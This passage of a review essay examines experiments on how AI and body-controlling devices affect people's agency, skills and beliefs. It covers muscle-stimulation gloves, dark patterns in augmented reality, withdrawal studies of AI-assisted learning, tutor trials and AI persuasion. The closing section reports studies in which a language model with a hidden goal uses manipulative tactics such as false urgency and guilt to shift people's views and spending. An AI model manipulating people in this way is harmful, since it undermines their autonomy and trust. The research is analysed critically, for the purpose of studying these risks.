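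The result for little-finger release is more surprising, because wearers could open the hand whenever they liked but recovered only 8 of the 33.5 points they had lost with random release. One likely reason is that they still could not control when the hand closed. One person said that it had started closing while "my brain was still thinking". The gesture was also unfamiliar, and some people found it stressful, so it is unclear from the study how much each factor mattered.

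The evidence is weaker for Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the glove reduced physical effort, increased mental load and lowered trust, which rests mostly on the interviews. Five people were relieved to grip with less effort, and four doubted whether they could trust a glove that acted unpredictably. Scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly overall. Only frustration rose significantly, from 28 to 48 out of 100, and only with random release.

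Some participants also worried about dependence. One had begun to expect the hand to move by itself, and another wondered whether constant use would slow their own reactions. Such expectations can form within a single session, but one session is too short to show whether constant use weakens reflexes.

### A sense for Wi-Fi

In *Exploring Superpower Design Through Wi-Fi Twinge*, Liu, Semertzidis and colleagues (2024) tested muscle stimulation outside the laboratory. Their device bends the fingers and wrist of one arm when it detects Wi-Fi, with longer contractions for stronger signals. At the highest level, the current is on for 0.8 seconds of every second. Twelve people wore the device for 30 to 40 minutes a day over five days while they cooked, commuted or worked. One participant could not press certain keys, and another became so slow that they missed a train.

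The wearers felt more helpless than usual. Their average score for negative agency was 11.25, compared with 7.25 without the device. Their positive and total scores did not change significantly. The researchers collected the comparison scores from the same people six months later, so other changes in their lives may explain part of the difference. They also scored the questionnaire differently from the Flytrap Hand study, so the two studies' scores are not comparable.

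Many wearers got used to the twinges, usually within three days. One said that when they weren't paying attention, it felt as if their own body had made the movement. If this is common, people can regain a sense of agency because they have stopped noticing the device, while it still moves their hand. Questionnaire scores would then improve even though nobody had regained any control. One person's remark is weak evidence, but it is a good reason for longer studies to measure actual control separately from the sense of agency.

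The twinges also changed what some people believed. One parent began to worry that the Wi-Fi at home was harming their children, although current evidence does not support this fear. The device had correctly detected a lot of Wi-Fi. Liu and colleagues suggest that feeling the signals in the body may have increased the fear in a way that an app showing signal strength would not. A company could exploit this by making accurate information about something harmless feel like a warning.

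The two devices also carry different risks of deskilling. In the Flytrap Hand paper, Liu and colleagues argue that strengthening an existing ability may erode it, whereas adding a new sense leaves existing skills intact. People cannot feel Wi-Fi unaided, so they have no such skill to lose. They could still become dependent on a new sense, for example if they took a job that required it.

### Dark patterns people can see and feel

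Augmented-reality glasses can influence their wearer without moving her body. Meinhardt, Demharter and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios*, showed 74 people in the United States 13 short videos of a walk through a German city, as if seen through such glasses. One video added only useful information, such as directions and the weather. Each of the other 12 also applied one of four dark patterns to a restaurant, a pair of shoes or a passer-by. In one, a countdown urged the viewer to buy the shoes at half price. In another, the glasses announced that they had booked a table without asking the viewer. In a third, a heart and a padlock covered a woman's face, with an offer to unlock it by upgrading to the "pro version".

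All twelve made viewers less comfortable and less willing to use the glasses, and increased their reactance, or urge to resist. Average willingness to use the glasses was 4.67 out of 7 for the plain video, 3.14 when the glasses hid things behind a payment or subscription, and 3.64 for emotional appeals, such as hearts around the passer-by and the words "She likes you". Viewers particularly disliked the covered face and a video in which the glasses put the shoes in their shopping basket.

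These results support the reply that people resist manipulation, at least when they can see it. They provide little evidence about the hidden persuasion that Rosenberg predicts. The viewers also had nothing to buy or refuse, so the study measured their opinions, not their behaviour. Meinhardt and colleagues cite an earlier augmented-reality experiment that observed choices. In that experiment, more people agreed to share personal data when the designers interfered with a virtual menu, for example by placing it behind a street light.

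Tang, Venkatraj and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Haptics*, tested whether an unpleasant vibration could change people's choices. They asked 40 people at a university to use a phone to fill in a survey about an invented networking platform. Three of the questions were requests, such as for permission to send a newsletter or share an email address. For half the participants, answering "No" to one of these set off three strong pulses in the phone's case. Three people in this group then changed their answer about the newsletter from "No" to "Yes", compared with a net change of one in the control group.

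The final numbers are less impressive. The paper reports that four of the 17 people who felt the pulses accepted the newsletter, compared with five of 20 in the control group. This leaves out three people who agreed to every request and so never felt a pulse. If they are included, which is fairer, four of 20 people in each group accepted at first, and in the end seven accepted in the pulse group and five in the control group. A difference of two people could easily be due to chance. Some participants also said that the vibration made them want to choose "No" even more.

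Tang and colleagues argue that small effects in one direction could have a big impact if companies used such patterns at scale. But an experiment with 40 people cannot detect an effect on, say, one person in 100, and if the true effect is zero, using the patterns on more people would not change that.

### Whether an unpleasant device proves anything about products

A sceptic could object that Liu and colleagues designed random release to take away control, so it is unsurprising that people felt less in control, and that no sensible company would sell a glove that drops what its wearer is holding. The same objection applies to Wi-Fi Twinge, which its designers built to be a nuisance.

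In both papers, the researchers reply that designers should look for harmful effects early, because mistakes may be hard to correct once a technology is widely used. A deliberately unpleasant device draws attention to choices that wearers might overlook in a comfortable one, such as who decides when the hand opens. The researchers compare this to studying dark patterns in order to expose them before anyone exploits them.

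This is a good defence of the method, but it supports only modest conclusions. A provocative device can show that a design choice is able to cause a problem, but not how often products cause it. A crash test also creates conditions that the carmaker hopes will never occur, but it tests the car that people will buy rather than a device built for the experiment.

The little-finger release is the best evidence for the researchers' reply. It gave wearers a way to let go, which is an obvious remedy for a glove that takes control, but their sense of agency remained low. Changing when the stimulation occurs may work better. Liu and colleagues recommend tying it to signs that the wearer is about to move, such as early muscle activity or gaze direction. Earlier studies they cite found that people kept some sense of agency when the stimulation matched their own movements.

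Provocation is less useful for studying devices that people enjoy. Three people disliked Wi-Fi Twinge, and one of them said they would not use it again, so its unpleasantness protected them. The critics worry most about assistants that people are glad to wear all day. If such an assistant steers its wearer smoothly, she may report a strong sense of agency, and the questionnaires in these studies would not detect the steering.

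The samples are also too small to rule out rare harms. If a device seriously harmed one wearer in 20, a study of 12 people would have a 54 per cent chance of including nobody who was harmed. For the Flytrap Hand, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone with a muscle disorder, a past arm injury or a bad experience of muscle stimulation. This was prudent, but it removed some of the people most likely to react badly. Nobody wore Wi-Fi Twinge for more than three hours and 20 minutes in total, far too short a time to detect the loss of a skill.

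### Computers that control the body at work

Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2026) look beyond a single session in *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies*, which reports on a five-day workshop where 24 researchers collected 118 problems with such devices. These are expert judgments, and the organisers acknowledge that they invited people they knew or could find online and could have included more sceptics.

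Several of the problems involve over-reliance or deskilling. A worker in an exoskeleton may gradually lift heavier loads, then misjudge one and drop it. Muscle stimulation can guide a person's hand to draw how air flows around a model car, but the person may learn nothing about airflow. The experts also worry about who is responsible if a stimulated arm hits somebody, especially when the device depends on a distant data centre and several companies.

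As a first step, Mueller and colleagues suggest giving every such device a kill switch. This would help a wearer whose glove malfunctions, but it would help less against pressure from an employer. One existing device moves typists' hands away from the keyboard so that they take breaks. An employer with a deadline could override the breaks, or workers could feel obliged to turn the device off and lose their breaks even though the switch worked. Testing the device on one volunteer would not reveal this pressure, because no employer is present.

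### When only one of two people has AI help

In *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025) recruited 570 people in Britain and the United States and analysed the answers of 484. Each person played one of two games, once, with an anonymous partner. In some pairs, only one player could ask a chatbot for advice, and both players knew which one. In the control pairs, neither player could.

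In the Trust Game, Player A can end the game with 10 points each or trust Player B. If A trusts B, B can either give both players 15 points or take 30 and leave A with nothing. The researchers gave the chatbot to A in some pairs and to B in others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time, and only A ever had the chatbot:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 20 each | A gets 0, B gets 30 |
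| A defects | A gets 30, B gets 0 | 10 each |

AI help did not significantly change how often people cooperated in either game, but the study was too small to rule out an effect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 48 per cent of A players cooperated without the chatbot and 28 per cent with it. This large difference was not statistically significant in a sample of fewer than 100 pairs.

Suppose that the difference is real. If B cooperates, B's expected score falls from 0.48 × 20 = 9.6 points to 0.28 × 20 = 5.6. If B defects, it falls from 19.6 to 15.6. B, who used no AI, loses four points either way. The A players gain two points on average, because a fifth of them switch to defecting and earn ten points more each. Researchers who measured only the players with the chatbot would conclude that it had helped them, although each pair would be two points worse off on average.

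An experiment on two interacting people therefore comes closer to the system level than a test of a wearer alone. It can detect harm to someone who does not use the technology and show whether one person's gain is another's loss. The Flytrap Hand study could not have detected either, even with more participants.

Players' impressions changed more clearly than their choices. In the Trust Game, players rated the fairness of the set-up at 64 out of 100 when nobody had AI, 67 when player A had it, and 53 when player B had it. They may have minded more when B had it because B could take everything. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players without the chatbot rated competitiveness higher than players who had it.

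Some of the other findings are less reliable. The share of B players who expected A to cooperate in the Trust Game fell from 82 per cent to 53 per cent when A had the chatbot, but the comparison includes only 41 people. According to the paper's text, this share rose when B had the chatbot, but its chart shows an even lower figure of 43 per cent. Shen and colleagues also report that people without AI saw their assisted partners as less warm. The same gap between A and B players appeared when nobody had AI, so it may simply reflect B's ability to betray A.

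The chatbot ran on Llama 3 8B, a small model that was not designed for strategy and had no information about the other player. People followed its suggestions about two thirds of the time. A stronger assistant might change behaviour more, and so might repeated games, in which people can build a reputation, retaliate or come to depend on the advice.

The experiment never gave both players in a pair an assistant, so it could not test the effects of shared software. If both players consulted the same model, it might help them cooperate, but one piece of bad advice could also mislead them both. To test this, researchers could have large groups play for many rounds, give some groups one shared model and others a mixture of models, and introduce a fault partway through.

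## Experiments on skill and reliance when people work with AI

In Shen, Karpus and colleagues' games, players with a chatbot kept it until they had made their choice, so the games didn't show how they would play after losing it. To study dependence, researchers need to let people work with AI, take it away, and compare their unaided work with that of people who never had it.

### Why researchers take the AI away

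Work done with AI reflects the abilities of both the person and the machine. If two sales representatives send whatever their AI glasses draft, their letters are equally good, even if only one of them could still write without help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 people, in which ChatGPT significantly improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned.

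In a withdrawal experiment, researchers randomly assign people to practise with or without AI, then remove the AI and give everyone the same test. The AI has done harm if the people who used it score lower than those who practised without it. A drop in performance when the AI is removed is not, by itself, evidence of harm, because almost anyone does worse when help ends, just as people do sums more slowly without a calculator.

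Tests differ in difficulty, so researchers usually express the gap in standard deviations (SD) of people's scores. A loss of 0.2 SD would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and a loss of 0.4 SD to about the 34th.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which Grace Liu and four colleagues published in April 2026, reports three withdrawal experiments. The researchers recruited 1,222 people online in the United States for sessions of about 13 to 15 minutes.

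In the first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone faced the same three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right. The researchers treated skipping as a sign of low persistence.

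Those who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the final problems, compared with 74 per cent in the control group. Part of this gap may be an artefact of how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but kept those who had copied answers from the AI. Together with an attention check, this rule excluded 26 per cent of the control group and only 3 per cent of the AI group.

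The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. The control group also got a sidebar, which contained solutions they had already seen, and lost it when the other group lost the AI. The gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

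| | Fractions, original experiment | Fractions, corrected experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Problems before the AI disappeared | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Solved unaided, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved unaided, control group | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Difference | −0.45 SD | −0.20 SD | −0.42 SD |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, control group | 11% | 7% | 1% |

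All the differences are statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the corrected fractions experiment. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* gives the overall loss as about 0.42 SD, but that is the result for reading. The corrected fractions experiment is the largest of the three, and its loss of 0.20 SD is a safer estimate for arithmetic. That loss amounts to about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people.

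Ten minutes with a chatbot probably didn't erase arithmetic that adults had learned at school. The control group had just practised 11 fraction problems and seen the right answer after each mistake, while many AI users had only copied answers, so the AI users may just have missed a warm-up. Liu and her colleagues suggest that instant answers also make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Annoyance at losing the AI could have the same effect, especially when there is no penalty for skipping problems. The researchers tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

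The AI had the correct solutions, so these people were not over-relying on it. The experiments are about a possible first step towards dependence, and a more accurate AI would not prevent that step.

### Asking for answers or for hints

In the corrected fractions experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27 per cent had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12 per cent had not used the AI. People who had asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for people who had asked for hints and 77 per cent for the control group. Those who had asked for answers also skipped more problems.

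People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results don't show that hints are harmless. Those who ignored the AI solved 89 per cent of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group, although neither group had used any AI. The most likely explanation is that people who turn down the AI's answers are more able or more motivated to begin with. The same could be true of people who ask for hints. All the groups did about equally well on the pretest, but it consisted of three easy problems, so it could hardly distinguish good participants from very good ones.

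*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar experiment with logic puzzles. People took a test without AI before and after a phase in which they might have access to it. They used the AI more when access cost less, and those who asked it for help did worse on the later test. This again links heavier use to weaker results but doesn't prove that the use caused them, since people who find puzzles hard have more reason to ask for help.

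### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Many people first encounter a new skill at work, under pressure to finish a task. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. None had used it before, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

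The AI group scored 50 per cent on average and the control group 67 per cent, a difference of 0.74 SD. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the control group in about 25, but this difference was not significant. Some people spent more than 30 per cent of the available time writing questions to the assistant. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the widest gap was on debugging questions, which ask people to find and explain errors in code. The result is somewhat more credible because it is unwelcome to Anthropic, which sells coding assistants. It also matters for supervision, because programmers who cannot find errors will struggle to check code that an AI has written.

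Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 65% | 22 min |
| Handed over all the coding | 39% | 19.5 min |
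| Started alone, then handed over more and more | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 24% | 31 min |

The programmers who delegated everything to AI saved time but learned much less than the control group, which worked without it. Those who asked only about concepts learned about as much as the control group, in slightly less time. These are the most encouraging results in the study but also the least certain, because only about four people on average followed each pattern, and they chose it themselves.

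The finding on speed is probably out of date. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models can often do a day's programming by themselves. A newer assistant would save more time, so a busy programmer would have more reason to delegate but would be no more likely to read the code it wrote.

### Experiments in which AI helped people learn

Some experiments that end with an unaided test have found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay in a supervised room. Those with access to ordinary AI tools scored 0.27 SD higher on a knowledge test taken without AI, and the gain was still there a week later. Access to the tools hardly changed the quality of their essays.

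AI access also made students more likely to break the rules on the test, so some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. But the result is consistent with other experiments on AI and learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports a pooled average gain of 0.19 SD across 14 of them (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29).

These results may differ because the AI replaced different kinds of work. In the fractions experiments, the AI solved the problems that would have given people practice. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with AI spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information, which is good preparation for a test of knowledge. The lost drafting practice might have mattered more if the test had been to write another essay alone. This fits the model of skill decay, in which a skill fades only if people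 delegate the work that exercises it, but no experiment has tested this explanation directly.

It is also unclear how long the losses last. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a 120-person trial by Barcaui in which people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the control group on a surprise test 45 days later. The result is worrying, but the trial tested how well people learned something new, not whether they lost a skill they already had.

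The best-known study in this area, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), is weaker evidence of dependence than its fame suggests. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. Activity in different brain regions was least connected in the ChatGPT users. Lower brain activity while a machine writes is not alarming in itself. The recordings would be evidence of dependence only if the difference persisted when people stopped using ChatGPT. Only 18 people returned for the session in which ChatGPT users had to write alone, which is too few to establish that. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* counts the study among earlier ones with small samples, and Stankovic and colleagues, in a published comment, also criticised its analysis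 of the recordings.

### Three trials of AI tutors

An AI tutor is supposed to teach its users to manage without it, so trials of tutors are a good test of whether designers can avoid deskilling. The results of three trials reported in 2026 seem to contradict one another.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. In 24 of the 48 classes, chosen at random, teachers used the Gemini model's Guided Learning feature in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with the AI, and the class then discussed what they had learned. These classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

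*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. In randomly chosen year groups, pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, a website whose AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied a GPT-4o-based study assistant at the University of Maryland. They randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer it to their students. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with access than in sections of the same course without it.

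| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Role of the AI | Part of lessons that teachers led | Optional help during compulsory practice | Optional help on the course website |
| Usual kind of help | Guiding questions | Hints and questions | Direct answers |
| Actual use | 69% of pupils had at least 12 hours | The median pupil wrote to it on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
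| Measure | Mathematics test by an outside organisation | School district's mathematics test | Course grades |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD |

The Sierra Leone pupils used the AI far more, and in a more demanding way. Only 5 per cent of their conversations focused on getting answers, and the AI gave a direct solution in 2.1 per cent of its messages. But teachers planned and led the lessons, so the gain can't be attributed to the AI alone. Google was evaluating its own product, though it registered its plan in advance and an outside organisation ran the tests. The size of the gain is also uncertain, with a range of 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Stronger pupils gained most, and by the trial's estimates a pupil who started one SD below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD.

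In Tennessee, the gains were similar to those found in separate studies of Khan Academy practice without AI. The trial's own control group had ordinary remedial lessons with a mix of teaching and other software, so Oreopoulos and Low cannot rule out that the AI tutor helped a little. But pupils had little chance to learn from the tutor or become dependent on it, because they consulted it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5 per cent of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

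### Why the Maryland result is hard to believe

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the fall in grades at Maryland, which looks like the best evidence that AI tutors do harm, is too large for a tool that so few students opened. The estimated fall across all courses was 0.29 SD, which is not significant at the 5 per cent level. If it came only from the 15 per cent of students who used the assistant, they would have lost an average of about 0.29/0.15 = 1.9 SD each. That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3 per cent, and about 40 per cent of the users had only one session.

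The assistant could have affected students who never used it, for example if their instructors taught differently because it was available. Recorded participation in online course activities did fall by 0.90 SD. But instructors also set and grade their own coursework, and with only 30 instructors, chance could easily put more strict graders in one group. Students in both groups could also use ChatGPT or any other private tool, so the trial did not compare students who had AI with students who had none.

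The trial is also a poor test of tutoring. The assistant had a mode that guided students towards an answer, but Bartanen says only two instructors had it switched on at the end of the term. Liu and colleagues found that about 74 per cent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7 per cent were for feedback on their own work. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) quotes the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, as saying that the study had no clear findings. The university has held off on a wider release.

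A larger trial, which ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026, found a more positive result using a better measure. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors in applied science and mathematics courses design their own AI tools, and randomly decided which classes would get them first. Some instructors built role-plays with simulated clients, and others built coaches that answer a question with another question. Scores rose by 0.32 SD on exams that students took without AI, mostly on paper and under supervision. Because students took the exams without AI, the trial was a kind of term-long withdrawal test.

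The researchers credit the instructors' freedom to design for their own students. That may be right, but Maryland's instructors could also choose the course materials and the mode of help, and hardly any changed the default. The difference may have more to do with how much support and encouragement instructors had. Li and colleagues' trial was too small to show which of the 33 types of tool worked.

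### Making people think before the AI answers

One safeguard is an assistant that guides users instead of just giving them the answer. Bastani and colleagues tested this in 2025 with high-school pupils practising mathematics. According to Oreopoulos and Low, pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version that gave only tutor-style guidance avoided this harm, although *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* calls it only a partial remedy.

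Another safeguard is to make people answer before they see the AI's suggestion. To test whether this reduces over-reliance, researchers need an AI that is sometimes wrong, so they can count how often people accept its wrong suggestions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran such a test with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They compared designs that forced people to think, including one in which people decided before seeing the AI's advice, with designs that only explained the advice. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more, though they mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would tend to drop the most effective safeguards.

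Forcing people to work alone first can also reduce how much they learn. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) offered 334 university students money for doing well on an economics exam. Some studied from a textbook alone, some could use an AI tutor throughout, and some had to read for ten minutes before the tutor became available. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD overall, but students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to wait. Reading is not the same as attempting a problem, so this does not refute having people attempt an answer first, but it shows that a plausible restriction can reduce learning. The students also had a reason to learn, unlike people paid a flat fee to do fractions online.

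Most of the instructors in Li and colleagues' trial required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. The good exam results suggest that this rule is at least compatible with learning, but it can be hard to enforce. One instructor changed the AI's instructions several times, "but it kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

At work, the main drawback of answering before seeing the AI's answer is the time it takes, and the time needed to catch each additional error grows as the AI improves. Suppose a clerk makes 100 decisions a day with an AI that gets five wrong. Deciding first takes an extra minute each time and raises the share of errors the clerk catches from 40 to 80 per cent. The clerk then spends 100 minutes to catch two more errors, or 50 minutes for each. If a better AI gets only one decision in 200 wrong, each additional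 error caught takes 500 minutes. That may still be worthwhile for drug doses, but few employers would accept it for routine letters. Answering first on a random tenth of the decisions would take less time and still provide some practice and an occasional check, though it would catch far fewer errors.

How well a safeguard in one product works also depends on what other products are available. A pupil whose AI tutor withholds an answer can ask another chatbot for it. Researchers can prevent this in a supervised room, but a school can't prevent it at home. A company that sells a demanding tutor may lose customers to one whose product gives answers more readily.

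### From one session to a whole profession

The experiments that measure skill most carefully are also the shortest. The fractions and reading sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the programmers had 35 minutes. The long-term effect cannot be estimated by multiplying the loss from one session by the number of sessions. If one session a day lowered skill by 0.2 SD and the losses added up, skill would fall by 4 SD over 20 working days, and almost every regular user would be less skilled than almost everyone else. That has not happened, so the effect must either fade between sessions or level off. The experiments cannot show which of these happens, or at what level the effect would settle.

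The longer trials lasted from eight weeks to two years, but they followed pupils and students who were acquiring skills. None followed experienced workers who stopped using a skill they already had, so evidence on such workers has to come from field data on groups such as doctors. A trial could test this by randomly assigning some experienced staff to work one day a week without AI for two years, then testing everybody on an unannounced day without it. This would require the employer to accept slower work during the trial and the staff to agree to the test.

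All these trials also leave the surrounding institutions unchanged. When GPT-5 disappeared from the sidebar, everyone in the AI group lost it, much as they would in an outage, but each person was working alone on problems whose answers nobody needed. The 35-minute experiment with 52 programmers did not change whether their employers hired juniors or how fast their clients expected work. Randomising whole classes or year groups, as in Sierra Leone and Tennessee, captures some of the effects people have on each other, but not the effects of every school in a country adopting the same tutor and training its new teachers accordingly.

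No experiment has randomised a whole profession, and it is hard to see how one could, since a country has no second medical profession to compare with the first. The closest practical design would introduce AI in randomly chosen regions some years before the others. The comparison would still be imperfect, because doctors would move between regions and students everywhere would choose their specialties based on what they expected AI to do next.

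## Experiments on whether AI assistants change beliefs and choices

Trials of tutors and coding assistants measure what people can do after using AI, while other experiments measure what people believe and choose after using it. Discussions of these other experiments often conflate three questions, which are whether an AI can persuade people, whether it does so by manipulation, and whether it still persuades them when it is part of a tool they use for something else. The first two are worries about any chatbot, but the third is specific to augmentation, because the sales representative puts on her glasses to find an address, not to hear an argument.

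### What knowing the person adds

AI can persuade people in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. Models instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, while those instructed to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

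Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, about a fifth of what the instruction to use facts added. The researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. No personalisation method added more than one point.

In the restaurant example of Rosenberg's influence loop, learning which of the four tactics worked best on each wearer helped only because the best tactic differed from person to person. Hackenburg and colleagues' result looks more like the case in which one tactic works best on almost everybody.

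The result does not rule out a feedback loop that becomes more persuasive over time. The models had information about people's identities and views, but not about which arguments had worked on them before, whereas smart glasses could have years of such records. One method resembled a loop within a single conversation. At each turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. Selecting replies this way added 2.3 points for open-source models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. The second model was trained on other people's conversations, so its predictions were mostly based on what persuades people in general.

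Some smaller studies have found larger effects. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which tailored messages from ChatGPT influenced people significantly more than untailored ones. It also describes an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants, in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81 per cent higher odds of persuading people than a human without it. Because both the persuader and the information differed, that comparison cannot isolate the effect of personalisation. The studies also used different methods of personalisation, which may partly explain why their results differ.

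In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people faced an invented situation they had no prior knowledge of, and an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation. The results suggest that people tend to side with the assistant over the expert even when it knows nothing about them, so an assistant may not need personal information to persuade them.

### What manipulation adds

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants first stated a preference. A third then read cards that favoured one side, while the rest discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. For half of these conversations,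 Gemini had instructions not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. For the other half, it had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency.

Participants could then act on their final view by giving up part of their bonus pay to support a campaign group or try a supplement, or by staking an extra bonus on their investment strategy. The researchers explained afterwards that the groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

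| Share of participants | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI with a hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides: public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides: investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides: supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money: public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money: investments | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money: supplements | 10% | 10% | 11% |

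The figures for changing sides cover only people who initially disagreed with the side that the cards or the AI favoured. Both versions of the AI changed far more minds than the cards did on public policy and investments. The effects on behaviour were smaller. More people agreed to sign a petition after talking to the AI (about 40 per cent, against 34 per cent with cards), but the difference in donations was not significant. More people also staked their bonus on their investment strategy, but they staked it on whichever strategy they had chosen, so a conversation may simply have made them more confident.

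The AI had no significant effect on behaviour when the topic was supplements. People also found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on this topic, perhaps because of its safety training. The cards, which looked like reviews by other users, were unusually persuasive.

In the public policy experiments, the AI was about equally persuasive whether or not it was instructed to use manipulative tactics, although they appeared in 30.3 per cent of its replies with the instructions and 8.8 per cent without them. People changed their minds less when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it blamed other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, since an AI might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. The tactics made the clearest difference in the experiments on supplements, where 55 per cent of people changed sides when the AI was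 instructed to use them, compared with 41 per cent when it was not.

However, the study does not compare manipulation with honest persuasion, because Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as having transparent goals, and both versions of the AI hid theirs. A third version that stated which side it was on would have shown how much the concealment mattered. Results for participants in India also differed significantly from those for participants in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company cannot test its assistant in one country and assume the results hold everywhere.

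### Writing assistants with an opinion

An AI assistant can sway people by completing their sentences, without openly arguing for a view. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an early experiment in which a biased writing assistant swayed its users, most of whom did not notice the bias. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, a member of the team, said that writing with the AI "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

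*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, while others saw pro-testing suggestions of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing Tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

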